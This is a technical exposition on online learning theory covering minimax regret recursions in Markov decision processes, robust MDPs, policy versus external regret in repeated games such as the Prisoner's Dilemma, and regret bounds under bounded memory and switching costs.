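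The same difference explains an exception that Mannor and Shimkin found. If the opponent alone controls the transitions, the learner can reach the benchmark, and Yu and colleagues note that it can do so by running a separate no-regret algorithm in each state. This is consistent with the two-state example, where the learner has no influence on the state and yet has external regret of 50 over 100 rounds. The environment in that example follows a stationary strategy, since it always assigns a cost of 1 to the occupied state. Every policy incurs that cost in each round, so the regret by Mannor and Shimkin's benchmark is 0.

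## Computing minimax regret backwards, round by round

The proofs so far bounded the regret of particular learners. One can also compute minimax regret directly, by finding the best play in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Guan and colleagues do this for Markov decision processes and use the calculation to explain why closed-loop environments cause trouble. They are right that these environments cause trouble, but their explanation is wrong, and their recursion computes the value of a different game from the one they define.

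### The method without a state

Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2012), in *Relax and Localize*, developed the method for problems without a state. Suppose the learner has N actions and sees every cost function in full, and write f^t for the list f_1, …, f_t. The conditional value V_t(f^t) is the best guarantee the learner still has after t rounds. It counts the learner's future costs and subtracts the comparator's total over the whole game. After the last round only the comparator's part is left:

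V_T(f^T) = −min_i Σ_t f_t(i).

In earlier rounds the learner picks action probabilities q, and the environment picks the worst cost function for them:

V_t(f^t) = inf_q sup_f { q·f + V_{t+1}(f^t, f) }.

Here q·f is the learner's average loss in the round. V_0, the value at the start of the game, is the minimax regret, and the learner's best strategy is to play the minimising q in every round.

With two actions, this recursion has an exact solution. Let L_1 and L_2 be the actions' total costs so far, and let S be the sum of T − t independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. Then

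V_t = −(L_1 + L_2)/2 + ½ E|L_1 − L_2 + S|.

In the worst possible future, then, a fair coin flip decides each round which action costs 1 and which costs 0. For T = 100 rounds, the minimax regret is about 3.98. The exponential weights bound, √((T ln N)/2), is about 5.9 with N = 2 actions.

Few problems have such a neat solution, so Rakhlin and colleagues replace the conditional value with an upper bound that is easier to compute. They call a sequence of functions V̂_t an admissible relaxation if it satisfies the two equations above with "at least" in place of "equals". The learner then picks the q that minimises the right-hand side with V̂ in it. Whatever f_t the environment announces, admissibility gives

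q_t·f_t ≤ V̂_{t−1}(f^{t−1}) − V̂_t(f^t).

Summing this inequality over the rounds cancels everything except the first and last terms, so the learner's total exceeds the best action's total by at most V̂_0. The inequality holds for every f_t, so the guarantee applies whether or not the environment responds to the learner.

Exponential weights come from the relaxation

V̂_t = (1/η) ln Σ_i exp(−η L_i) + η(T − t)/8.

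At the end of the game, the first term is at least −min_i L_i, as the definition requires. In each round, q·f plus the change in the first term is at most η/8, and the second term falls by exactly η/8. At the start, V̂_0 is (ln N)/η + ηT/8, which equals √((T ln N)/2) for the best η.

Rakhlin and colleagues use a close relative of this relaxation that retunes η in every round. They derive mirror descent and versions of follow-the-perturbed-leader in the same way. Functions like V̂ had long appeared in regret proofs as potential functions, but Rakhlin and colleagues write that the origin of the good ones "has always been a mystery (at least to the authors)". They explain these functions as upper bounds on the conditional value. The most general bound replaces the unknown future with costs multiplied by random signs, much as the coin flips do in the two-action problem, and for many problems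 it is within a factor of about two of the conditional value.

### Adding a state

Guan and colleagues extend the recursion by giving the conditional value a second argument, the state x in which the next round begins. The comparator's total is now Ψ(f^T), the lowest steady-state cost of any stationary policy, and the recursion reads

V_T(x, f^T) = −Ψ(f^T),

V_t(x, f^t) = inf_q sup_f { Σ_u q(u) f(x, u) + Σ_y K(y | x, q) V_{t+1}(y, f^t, f) }.

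K(y | x, q) is the probability of moving from state x to state y when the learner draws its action from q. Guan and colleagues state that V_0 at the initial state is the minimax regret against an open-loop environment. The minimising q balances the loss in the current round against the worst case over later rounds.

Nobody could run this calculation for a system of realistic size, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The list f^t matters only through its running sum, since steady-state costs add up, but that sum still contains a separate number for every pair of state and action. Guan and colleagues therefore define admissible relaxations here too, replacing "equals" with "at least". They prove that if the learner plays the minimising q for such a relaxation, its regret against any open-loop environment is at most V̂_0(x), where x is the initial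 state.

### What this recursion computes

The two-state example is a quick test of the recursion because its open-loop answer is known. Actions have no effect in this example, and the comparator's cost is the average of the two states' costs. If the system is in A in the last round, the worst cost function puts 1 on A and 0 on B, so the learner's cost is 1 and the comparator's is ½. If the system is in B, the worst function is the reverse, so the round adds ½ to the regret in either case. The same holds in every earlier round, so the recursion gives V_0 = T/2. For T = 100 this is 50, whereas the minimax regret against an open-loop environment is about 2.5.

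The recursion fails the test because the supremum over f comes after the state x is known, so the environment can choose a different f for each state the system might reach. Guan and colleagues derive the recursion from a nested formula that does not have this fault:

inf_{P_1} sup_{f_1} … inf_{P_T} sup_{f_T} E[Σ_t f_t(X_t, U_t) − Ψ(f^T)].

If each P_t is a complete rule that gives action probabilities for every state, this formula is the open-loop minimax regret, with a single expectation taken after all the choices. The recursion splits that expectation and puts one part between each supremum and the next, so the environment picks f_2 knowing X_2, f_3 knowing X_3, and so on.

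Letting the environment choose f after seeing the state can only raise the value, since an average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. Late in the example, A and B are almost equally likely, so an environment that must choose one f for both gains almost nothing from any choice, while one that chooses after seeing the state gains ½.

V_0 equals the minimax regret against the current-state environment when the comparator is chosen separately for each run (the measure R_in). If the learner plays the minimising q in every state, its regret against any such environment is at most V_0, as the next subsection shows. Conversely, an environment that knows the learner's strategy can work out which q the learner will use in each state and respond with the worst f for that q, which makes the regret at least V_0.

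A comment by Guan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They observe that the recursion applies the Shapley operator, the standard tool for stochastic games, in which two players influence a common state. But in these games both players see the state before they move.

The gap between the two values arises more generally. Take any stationary policy P with a unique steady state, and let m be the largest share of time it spends in any one state. Suppose the environment always assigns a cost of 1 to the state the system currently occupies and 0 to all others. The learner's total cost is T. The steady-state cost of P in each round is its share of time in the occupied state, which is at most m. Every learner's regret is therefore at least (1 − m)T.

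For the two-state example, m is ½ and the bound equals the 50 found above. With p = 0.1, the three-state system of Yu and colleagues spends about 0.526 of its time in the middle state under every policy, so the regret is at least 0.474T. That is nearly four times the 0.125T that their past-only opponent can guarantee.

Under the strong mixing condition, every system has a policy with m below 1, unless the system has a state that no action ever leaves. (If the policy that picks all actions with equal probability ends up in one state forever, no action leads out of that state.) So, if the environment may use any costs between 0 and 1, the recursion gives a value proportional to T in practically every system where the state matters.

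Working backwards from the last round, one can check that every admissible relaxation V̂_t is at least V_t. The guarantee V̂_0 is therefore also at least proportional to T, even though the theorem gives it only for open-loop environments, against which much lower regret is possible. Guan and colleagues say that admissible relaxations are difficult to derive when there is a state, because past actions affect current costs. For relaxations of this form the difficulty is worse than they suggest, because none can give a bound that grows more slowly than T.

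### The remark about closed-loop environments

After proving their guarantee for open-loop environments, Guan and colleagues ask what happens if the environment responds. They first recall the counterexample of Yu and colleagues, in which regret is proportional to T. Then they try to repeat their own proof. That proof starts with the last round and looks at the expected value of

f_T(X_T, U_T) + V̂_T(X_{T+1}, f^T).

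For an open-loop environment, they condition on the current state x_T and use admissibility to show that this is at most V̂_{T−1}(x_T, f^{T−1}). They then remove round T − 1 the same way, and so on. They argue that this fails for a closed-loop environment because f may depend on the whole path of states, so the expectation given that path cannot be replaced by one given only the current state and the learner's action probabilities there. They conclude that no similar result is available for a fully adaptive environment.

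The objection fails if we instead condition on the full history up to the announcement of f_T, which consists of all states up to X_T, all actions up to U_{T−1}, and all T cost functions.

1. Given this history, f_T is one particular function. It no longer matters how the environment arrived at it.
2. The learner's action U_T still has the probabilities q that the learner computed from X_T and f^{T−1}, because the environment chose f_T without seeing the draw.
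3. The next state still has the distribution K(· | X_T, U_T), since the transitions depend on nothing earlier.
4. The expected value of f_T(X_T, U_T) + V̂_T(X_{T+1}, f^T) is therefore exactly the expression in braces in the recursion, with V̂ in place of V, x = X_T and f = f_T. That is at most its supremum over f, and so at most V̂_{T−1}(X_T, f^{T−1}).

Averaging over histories removes the last round, and repeating the same four steps removes each earlier round. So this learner's regret is at most V̂_0 against every past-only or current-state environment as well.

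This does not contradict Yu and colleagues, because V̂_0 is itself proportional to T in their system. The induction works for closed-loop environments, but the bound it proves there is weak. The bound is equally weak for open-loop environments, but in that case the weakness comes from the method, which takes a separate supremum for each possible x_T even though an open-loop environment has to use the same f_T for all of them.

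The earlier split into steady-state costs failed against closed-loop environments because it multiplied the probability of a state by the cost of that state. The induction avoids this product by tracking the actual state from round to round, so it remains valid when the environment responds to the state, but it also gets no benefit when the environment cannot see the state.

Guan's 2015 dissertation has the same recursion and the same remark, except that it uses "minimax value" where the paper has "minimax regret". It states the open-loop condition more formally, as an assumption that f_t may depend on earlier cost functions but not on states or actions. However, its recursion doesn't enforce this assumption, because the supremum again follows the state.

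### A recursion that matches the environment

The following correction is worked out here and appears in neither text. Instead of the state, let the recursion carry the probability distribution μ of the state in the coming round. Instead of action probabilities for one state, let the learner choose a complete rule P. Then

W_T(μ, f^T) = −Ψ(f^T),

W_t(μ, f^t) = inf_P sup_f { Σ_{x,u} μ(x) P(u | x) f(x, u) + W_{t+1}(μK_P, f^t, f) }.

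The supremum is now outside the average over states, so the environment must choose one cost function for all states. As before, μK_P is the distribution one round later.

This is correct because an open-loop environment's choice of cost functions does not depend on the system's current state. The learner's expected cost in a round therefore depends on the past only through μ, which changes deterministically from round to round. This leaves a deterministic game in which the learner picks rules and the environment picks cost functions. Backward induction solves this game by unrolling the nested formula one round at a time. If μ puts all its weight on the initial state, W_0 is the open-loop minimax regret.

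In the two-state example, the learner's rule makes no difference. The worst-case f assigns a loss of 1 to the likelier state, so round t adds the 0.5 × 0.8^(t−1) found earlier, and the total is 2.5, as expected.

The same recursion covers the closed-loop environments, provided that μ describes the environment's information about the coming state. A past-only environment observes the state and action of each round once the round is over, so its μ for the next round is given by the transition probabilities from that state and action. For a current-state environment, μ puts all its weight on the state that the system has reached, and the recursion becomes that of Guan and colleagues. In both cases the recursion must average W_{t+1} over the possible outcomes of the round.

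| Environment | What μ is in the next round | Value in the two-state example, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The distribution that the learner's rules imply | 2.5 |
| Past-only | The transition probabilities from the latest state and action | 40.1 |
| Current-state | Certainty about the state reached | 50 |

All three values agree with the direct calculations made earlier.

The open-loop recursion is no better than the original one as an algorithm, because a distribution can take infinitely many values and each step optimises over rules for every state at once. It is useful as a definition because a relaxation built on it can be small. For example, under the strong mixing condition, MDP-E guarantees regret of order √T against every open-loop environment, so W_0 is at most of that order.

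### Why the algorithms still work

The algorithms of Guan and colleagues first apply the steady-state split described earlier, then use relaxations that do not depend on the current state. For each state x, the relaxation is a function of the relative values that the copy of the learner in x has received so far, and it must satisfy the stateless conditions of Rakhlin and colleagues. The exponential-weights relaxation satisfies them. Its starting value is 2L√(2T ln N), where L bounds the size of the relative values. Setting L = 3τ gives the 6τ√(2T ln N) in the regret bound for MDP-E.

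The split's error term is written in terms of distributions from the start, so the proof applies the open-loop assumption correctly there. No step takes a supremum over cost functions for one realised state.

The proof for the method based on linear optimisation refers back to the induction for the state recursion, but applies it to a problem in which the learner picks a point in a fixed region and incurs a linear loss. That problem has no state, and the argument is the one in *Relax and Localize*. The regret bounds for both kinds of algorithm therefore hold.

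### The same issue in robust decision processes

Researchers on robust Markov decision processes have studied a closely related question in much more detail. In that theory the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are uncertain. A controller picks actions to maximise its reward, and an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. The usual way to solve the problem is the robust Bellman equation, which assigns each state s a value

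u(s) = sup_q inf_k E[r(s, A) + β u(Y)].

The controller picks action probabilities q, and the adversary then picks the worst permitted transition probabilities k for that state. A is the action, Y is the next state, and β is a discount factor below 1.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ask when this equation gives the right answer. The controller and the adversary may each base their choices on the whole history, on the current state and the date, or on the current state alone, which makes nine combinations. The paper examines each combination under four sets of assumptions about the permitted choices, for 36 cases in all. The equation holds in 31 of them. The paper gives counterexamples for the other five, in all of which the controller can base its choices on more information than the adversary can.

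A small example shows what goes wrong. From a middle state, the controller goes left or right, and the adversary decides which side is good. The good side leads to a state with reward 1, and the bad side to a state with reward 0. Both states lead back to the middle, where the reward is 0.

If the adversary has to decide once and for all which side is good, a controller with a memory can try left, see what happens, and from then on always pick the good side. It then earns a reward of 1 every second round, or ½ per round. The long-run average Bellman equation instead lets the adversary choose again at each visit, after the controller has set its probabilities. The controller can then do no better than flip a coin, and the equation gives ¼ per round.

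The right answer is ¼ against an adversary that can name a different good side for each date, even if it must fix the whole list beforehand. If it chose the list by coin flips, every controller would average one success in two visits, so each controller must do at least that badly on some list. The answer is also ¼ against an adversary that can mix the two options, because it can make both sides good half the time, which leaves the controller nothing to learn.

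The recursion of Guan and colleagues errs in the same direction. A recursion over states chooses the opponent's move anew at each state, so the result is too pessimistic if the actual opponent cannot do that. However, the two opponents lack different information. The adversary in the robust problem sees the current state but cannot act on the past or the date, and the controller gains by finding out what it chose. An open-loop environment can act differently in every round but does not see the state. In the two-state example, this restriction lowers the regret from 50 to 2.5, even though the learner has nothing to find out.

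Wang and colleagues also consider how much the adversary may know about the current action, using the example of a shop that orders stock. If the adversary can choose a separate demand distribution for each order size, it can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. They consider this too much power for many applications, and there they prefer a permitted set that restricts the adversary's choices jointly across actions in the same state, so that demand can depend on the stock but not on the order. For a similar reason, regret analysis excludes environments that can respond to the current action.

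Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study long-run average rewards, which are closer to the steady-state costs used in regret analysis. They prove that if the Bellman equation has a solution, its average reward is the correct value when the controller and the adversary both use the history, when neither does, and when only the adversary does. The exception is again the case where only the controller does.

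For that case they find the correct value, provided that each side can steer the system between all states whatever fixed rule the other side follows. The value comes from the same equation with the order of choice reversed, so that the controller picks its action probabilities after the adversary picks the transition probabilities. In the left-right example the reversed equation gives ½, which is what the controller with a memory earns. Unless the two equations agree, no stationary policy gets arbitrarily close to the correct value, so the controller has to use its memory.

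## Policy regret and its conflict with external regret

In the two-state and three-state systems, closed-loop environments force external regret proportional to T, although no policy would have had a lower total loss than the learner's own. Conversely, a learner can have no external regret even though a different first action would have reduced its total loss to zero. Arora and colleagues concluded in 2012 that external regret is the wrong measure against environments that respond to the learner's actions. They proposed policy regret, which accounts for how the environment would have responded to the comparator.

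### The argument against external regret

It follows from the definitions that, against an environment that responds to the learner, nobody could in general have achieved the total that external regret assigns to a competitor, which here is a constant action. The conclusion drawn from this, that a learner has no clear reason to care about matching that total, is a judgement about what a benchmark is for, and anyone who defends external regret has to reject it.

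Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can get low external regret either by lowering its own cost or by raising its competitors' costs. In the second case it is, in the paper's words, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose the first round is free, and one action makes every action cost 1 in the next round, while after any other action the next round is free. A learner that repeats that one action for 100 rounds pays 99, and so does every competitor, so its external regret is 0. A learner that never takes it pays nothing, and its external regret is also 0.

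### One first action, punished for ever

Policy regret tells these two learners apart, but no learner can keep it low against every environment. Theorem 1 of the 2012 paper states that for any learner, some environment forces policy regret proportional to T. The proof constructs the environment:

1. Before round 1 the learner has a probability for each action. Take an action y with probability p above 0.
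2. All costs in round 1 are 0.
3. From round 2 on, every action costs 1 if the learner's first action was y. Otherwise every action costs 0.

The learner's expected total cost is p(T − 1). Any constant action other than y would have cost nothing, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1). External regret is 0 in every run, because in each round all actions cost the same.

With two actions, the environment punishes the likelier first action, so p is at least 1/2 and policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Over 100 rounds, the lower bound is 49.5 if the learner starts with a fair coin flip and 99 if its first action is certain. Seeing every cost function in full doesn't help, because the learner sees them only after its first action, the only one that matters. The bound is higher with more actions. With ten, the environment can punish every first action except the least likely one, so policy regret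 is at least 0.9(T − 1).

*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) gives an earlier example that works in much the same way. The game is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and the learner wins if the two differ. The opponent flips a fair coin for the first ten rounds, for example. If the learner's choices in those rounds match a particular string, the opponent plays tails in every later round, and otherwise it keeps flipping the coin. A competitor that knows the string can play it and then win every later round by playing heads. There are 1,024 possible strings, so there is at least one that the learner plays with probability no higher than 1 in 1,024. If the opponent uses that string, the learner will probably miss it and only break even on average.

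The reverse happens in the three-state system of Yu and colleagues, where the learner has linear external regret but no policy regret. A bound on either measure therefore does not imply a bound on the other.

### An environment that copies Exp3

Theorem 1 relies on a trap that no learner can foresee. Arora and colleagues also describe an environment that defeats the popular algorithm Exp3, although a very simple learner would do well in that environment. Exp3's probabilities in each round depend only on its past actions and the costs it incurred, so an environment that sees this history can compute them. It then sets the cost of each action j equal to the probability p_t(j) that Exp3 gives it.

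Each action's cost in round t is p_t(j), the probability that Exp3 plays it, so Exp3's expected cost is the sum of p_t(j)² over the k actions. This is at least 1/k per round, or T/k in total. Exp3 estimates the cost of the action it plays by dividing the observed cost by the action's probability. Here the two are equal, so each estimate is exactly 1, and an action's estimated total is the number of times Exp3 has played it. Exp3 therefore keeps moving towards whichever action it has played least and ends up spreading its play evenly. A learner that played one action throughout would have a far lower total cost. The environment's copy of Exp3 would add 1 to that action's estimated total in every round, so the action's probability, and therefore its cost, would shrink towards 0.

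With two actions, 10,000 rounds and the usual learning rate of √(2 ln k / (Tk)), Exp3 has an expected total loss of at least 5,000, while playing either action in every round would have given a loss of about 83. Exp3's pseudo-regret R_out is still below 167.

### When low regret on one measure rules out the other

A learner with low policy regret can still have high external regret, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding measure. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues showed this in 2018 with an environment in which low regret on either measure forces high regret on the other.

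Their example uses rewards. With costs instead, and with the names "hold" and "sell" for the two actions, a simple version looks like this:

| The learner's last two actions | Cost of hold | Cost of sell |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 1/2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 1 | 1 |

Selling after two holds is free, but the next two rounds then cost 1 each whatever the learner does. The best plan is to hold for ever, at 1/2 per round. Ignoring the first two rounds, two plans compare as follows:

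| Plan | Total cost | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | T/2 | T/2 | 0 |
| Hold, hold, sell, repeated | 2T/3 | 0 | T/6 |

The learner that always holds has high external regret because selling would have had zero cost in every round under the announced costs. A competitor that always sells saves this amount every round and never goes through the two bad rounds that follow a sale.

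No plan escapes the conflict. Let a be the number of rounds in which the learner could have sold for free but held, and b the number in which it sold for free. Its external regret is at least a/2, because "always sell" would have saved 1/2 in each of the a rounds. Its total cost is T − a/2 − b, so its policy regret is T/2 − a/2 − b. Each free sale uses up three rounds, so a + 3b is at most T. Putting these together,

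external regret + 3 × policy regret ≥ T/2,

apart from a small constant. Both plans in the table meet this bound exactly.

The paper's main text sketches a symmetrical environment, in which taking either action twice in a row makes a reward available. That version doesn't work, because a learner that repeats sell, sell, hold, hold does well on both external and policy regret. The appendix uses the one-sided environment above. Its proof claims that low external regret leaves the learner with almost no reward, which is too strong, because the hold, hold, sell plan earns a third of a point per round. The theorem still holds because policy regret is at least T/6.

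### Opponents with interests of their own

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues doubt that such environments are common in practice, because an opponent in a game usually wants to do well for itself, not to inflict regret. They study two players in a repeated game, each using a learning algorithm that has low external regret and meets a condition they call stability. Under this condition, changing the other player's last m actions should hardly change the algorithm's action probabilities, and the changes over all T rounds should add up to at most S(T). Exponential weights and Exp3 are both stable, with S(T) of order m√T.

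Under these conditions each player's policy regret is also low. The advantage of any constant action a over the learner's actual play has two parts. The first is external regret, the advantage a would have had against what the opponent actually did. The second is what a would have gained because the opponent would have responded differently to it. Stability limits this second part to a constant times S(T), so policy regret is of order m√T.

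The result depends heavily on how the paper defines policy regret. In each round, its comparator replaces only the learner's last m actions and keeps the earlier ones. Keeping them makes no difference against an opponent that remembers only m rounds, but it can against one that plays exponential weights, which uses the whole history.

In the Stag Hunt game, a player can have low external regret and still lose far more than necessary. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each loses 0 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter loses 0.9 and the other loses 0.2. If both use exponential weights for T = 10,000 rounds and start with equal weight on each action, the average loss is at first 0.35 for hare and 0.45 for stag, so both drift to hare and each loses about 5,000 in total. External regret is low because stag is the worse choice against a partner who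 hunts hare. Policy regret under the 2018 definition is also low, because a few rounds of stag would hardly change the partner's behavior. But if one hunter had chosen stag from the start, the partner would have learned to do the same, and that hunter would have lost only about 130. Policy regret under the 2012 definition is therefore nearly T/2. External and policy regret agree here only if the comparator has too little time to change the opponent's behavior.

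When all players have low external regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which nobody gains by switching to a fixed action while the others carry on as before. The 2018 paper also defines a policy equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching when the others respond to the switch. When both players have low policy regret, their play converges to the set of policy equilibria. Policy equilibria include all coarse correlated equilibria and some others.

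### Tit-for-tat and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a natural example. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version where, with payoffs restated as losses, each player's loss is 0.4 if both cooperate and 0.8 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's loss is 0 and the cooperator's is 1. Defecting therefore gives a lower loss whatever the other player does.

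Suppose both players use tit-for-tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the other's previous move. They cooperate throughout, and each has a loss of 0.4 per round. Each player's external regret over T rounds is 0.4T, because always defecting against an opponent who kept cooperating would have given a loss of zero. In the actual game, defecting lowers a player's loss by 0.4 in that round, but the opponent copies the defection in the next round. This adds 0.4 to the player's loss if the player defects again, or 0.6 if the player returns to cooperation. Defecting is therefore worthwhile only in the last round, and no deviation can gain more than 0.4 over the whole game.

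Players with low external regret must end up defecting nearly all the time, with a loss of 0.8 per round, twice that of the tit-for-tat players. De Farias and Megiddo had already complained in 2003 that algorithms of this kind learn to defect even against tit-for-tat, because the algorithms cannot connect the opponent's cooperation with their own.

Liu and colleagues propose a measure called Repeated Policy Regret. It holds fixed each opponent's strategy, the rule that turns the history of play into action probabilities, but lets the history change with the comparator. Unlike the 2018 comparator, theirs may react to past play and change its rule over time. They prove that low regret against such a comparator is impossible without certain restrictions.

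- The comparator must change its rule slowly. Otherwise it can match any list of coin flips, and every learner loses T/2 against it.
- The comparator must not have a perfect memory. A single fixed rule could otherwise read the date from the length of the history and follow an arbitrary list of actions.
- The opponent must not have a perfect memory either.

The proof of the last point recasts Theorem 1 as a game. The opponent opens with one of two signals. In round 2 it copies the learner's first action if it sent one signal, and plays the opposite if it sent the other. From then on it repeats its own previous action. The opponent chooses the signal that makes it more likely to defect, given the learner's probabilities for its first action, so with probability at least 1/2 it defects from round 2 on. A comparator with the right first action would have met cooperation from round 2 on, so the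 learner's regret is at least T/8. The opponent needs to remember only one round, because from round 3 on its own last action determines its next one.

Liu and colleagues replace perfect memory with fading memory. If two histories end in the same n rounds, a player's probability of choosing any action after one history must be within a factor of 1 − γ^(n+1) and its inverse of the probability after the other, for some constant γ below 1. This excludes strict tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after one move and never after the other. One of their algorithms uses a simplified measure that changes the learner's strategy in only one round at a time, and its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. With two actions, the learner can then change the probability of an opponent's action by at most about 7 percentage points. This is a severe limit for a theory of opponents who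 respond, and Liu and colleagues themselves criticise the 2018 paper for assuming opponents who barely react to recent play.

Another of their algorithms works against any opponents who base their play on a fixed number of past rounds, act at random with some minimum probability, and change their strategies slowly. A tit-for-tat player that acts at random in one round out of ten would qualify. The algorithm brings average regret below ε once T is of order Δ/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the total change in the strategies of the opponents and the comparator.

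### What external regret still offers

A practical drawback of policy regret is that a learner cannot always compute it from the record of play. A learner that sees every cost function can compute its external regret this way, but its policy regret also depends on the costs the environment would have set after actions the learner never took. If a learner starts with y in Theorem 1's environment and then incurs a cost of 1 in every round, its record is the same as it would have been in an environment that sets every cost to 1 from round 2 on, regardless of the learner's actions. Its policy regret against the best constant action would be T − 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and it cannot tell from this one game which environment it faced.

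De Farias and Megiddo's compromise is an algorithm that follows one strategy at a time, for increasingly long stretches, and evaluates each strategy only by the rewards received while following it. Against any opponent, the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least as high as the best strategy's average over its own stretches. The algorithm doesn't need to guess what the opponent would have done. But its guarantee doesn't show how a strategy would have done if followed from the start, and in Theorem 1's environment all strategies look equally good or equally bad.

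External regret also bounds the learner's real cost without reference to hypothetical opponents. Suppose some fixed mix of actions has an expected cost of at most c per round, whatever the environment does. The best constant action does at least as well as the mix on the cost functions that the environment announced, so it costs at most cT. A learner with external regret R therefore has a total cost of at most cT + R, even against an environment that responds. This answers the 2012 argument, since a benchmark that nobody could have reached can still bound the learner's real cost. The bound may be poor, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where c is 0.8, the cost of mutual defection, and cooperation costs 0.4.

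Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi defend external regret on the grounds that equilibria rely on the same hypothetical. That defence is weaker since the 2018 paper, which gave policy regret its own equilibrium notion.

External regret is most convincing when a single learner hardly affects the environment. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) models a continuum of players who share resources such as roads, where the cost of each choice depends only on the proportion of players who make it. One player's switch changes no proportion, so the costs would have been the same, and external regret correctly measures how much lower that player's total cost would have been under the best fixed choice. The paper proves that if almost every player has sublinear regret, so does the population as a whole.

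The same reasoning works approximately for a finite number of players. If replacing one learner's whole history would change each cost in each round by at most ε, its policy regret and its pseudo-regret differ by at most εT. ε is tiny for one driver in a large city, but it can be close to 1 for an airline whose competitors may respond to a fare cut by cutting their own fares the next day.

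## Limits on the environment that make low regret possible

An environment can force regret proportional to T in two ways. It can react to what has just happened, such as the system's arrival in a particular state, which raises external regret. It can also make an early action increase losses for the rest of the game, which raises policy regret. Most proposed limits remove only one of these abilities, so they bound one kind of regret and can leave the other as large as before.

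### Bounded memory

Arora and colleagues limit the environment's memory. An environment has memory m if its cost function in round t depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. Their problem has no states, and the learner sees only the costs it incurs. The memory limit excludes the environment that punishes the learner's first action forever, because that environment needs a memory as long as the game.

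Limiting the environment's memory restores the connection between external regret and policy regret. External regret evaluates a constant action y after the learner's own past actions, while policy regret evaluates it as if the learner had always played y. If the environment remembers only the last m actions, the two evaluations agree once the learner has played y for m rounds in a row.

The learner therefore holds each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The method works with any bandit algorithm whose external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), even if the environment responds:

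1. At the start of each batch, the algorithm picks one action, and the learner plays it for τ rounds. The algorithm then receives only the average cost of the batch, so from its side the game lasts T/τ rounds.
2. In that shorter game, its total cost exceeds that of a constant action y by at most R(T/τ). Each of its rounds stands for τ real ones, so in real costs the excess is at most τR(T/τ). The cost of y here is what the learner would have paid for playing y in the current batch, after its own actions in the earlier ones.
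3. After the first m rounds of such a batch, the environment would remember nothing but y. From then on, y costs exactly what it would have cost if the learner had played it from the start.
4. In the first m rounds of a batch, the two costs can differ by up to 1 per round. This adds at most Tm/τ over all batches.
5. Fewer than τ rounds are left over at the end, and they add at most τ.

The policy regret is therefore at most

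τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For Exp3 with k actions, R(J) = √(7Jk ln k), so the first term is √(7k ln k × Tτ). This term grows with the batch length τ, while the second shrinks. They balance when τ is of order T^(1/3), which makes both of order T^(2/3). With two actions, a memory of one action and a million rounds, the best batch length is about 74 and the bound is about 40,400, or 4 per cent of the largest possible loss. In general, batching turns an external regret of order T^q into a policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

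A learner that knows m can leave the first m costs out of each batch's average, so that the average depends only on the current batch's action. An algorithm with a guarantee against open-loop environments is then enough. The learner can also choose its batch length to suit m, so that the bound grows with m^(1/3) instead of m + 1.

The hold-and-sell environment from the previous section has a memory of two. In batches of 50 rounds, the average loss per round is at most 0.52 for holding and at least 0.98 for selling. A batched learner therefore settles on holding, which is the best plan. Its external regret is high, as it must be for any learner with low policy regret in that environment.

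### What a switching fee costs

A simple environment with a memory of one fixes its ordinary losses in advance and adds a loss of 1 whenever the learner changes its action. The regret then depends heavily on what the learner can observe.

A learner with full information does not have to try an action to learn about it, so it can switch actions rarely. Two older algorithms, follow the lazy leader and the shrinking dartboard, keep the regret, including the switching fees, at order √T by reusing much of their randomness from one round to the next. An environment that predicts the learner's actions could exploit this reuse, but here only the fee depends on those actions.

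Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that a learner with bandit feedback can be forced to have regret of about T^(2/3) when each switch between actions adds 1 to its loss. In their environment, the loss of one action follows a random walk, and the loss of the other follows the same walk shifted up or down by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one action sees only a random walk and learns nothing about which action has the lower loss. It can compare them only by switching, and each comparison has noise of about size 1, so it needs about T^(2/3) switches to detect the difference. Those switches add about T^(2/3) to its loss. If it switches much less often, it may lose an extra T^(−1/3) in every round, which also adds up to T^(2/3) over T rounds.

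This proof has a weakness, because a random walk of T steps drifts as far as √T and so leaves the range from 0 to 1. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) fix this in *Bandits with Switching Costs* by using a different walk. The value in round t is the value in an earlier round plus fresh noise, and the earlier round's number is t with the last 1 in its binary form changed to 0. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then 0. Every value is a sum of at most about log T noise terms, so the walk stays in range if the noise is small. A switch reveals at most about log T useful comparisons, so the learner still has to switch often. The resulting lower bound is k^(1/3) T^(2/3), divided by a factor of order log T.

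The same construction shows that any bandit algorithm with regret of order √T without fees can be forced to switch on the order of T times, up to logarithmic factors. This answers a question Arora and colleagues had left open, whether Exp3 needs the batches. It does, because without them the fees alone can bring its policy regret close to order T.

Batching is not quite optimal. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, November 2026) found the exact rate, which for T much larger than k is k^(1/3) T^(2/3) divided by (log(2 + T/k))^(2/3), up to a constant. With two actions and a million rounds, the divisor is about 5.6, although the unknown constants could cancel an improvement of that size. Gan's learner switches at most four times per block, at random moments, and gives the most weight to the costs it sees just before and after a switch. Costs close in time share most of the common walk,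 so their difference gives more information about the actions.

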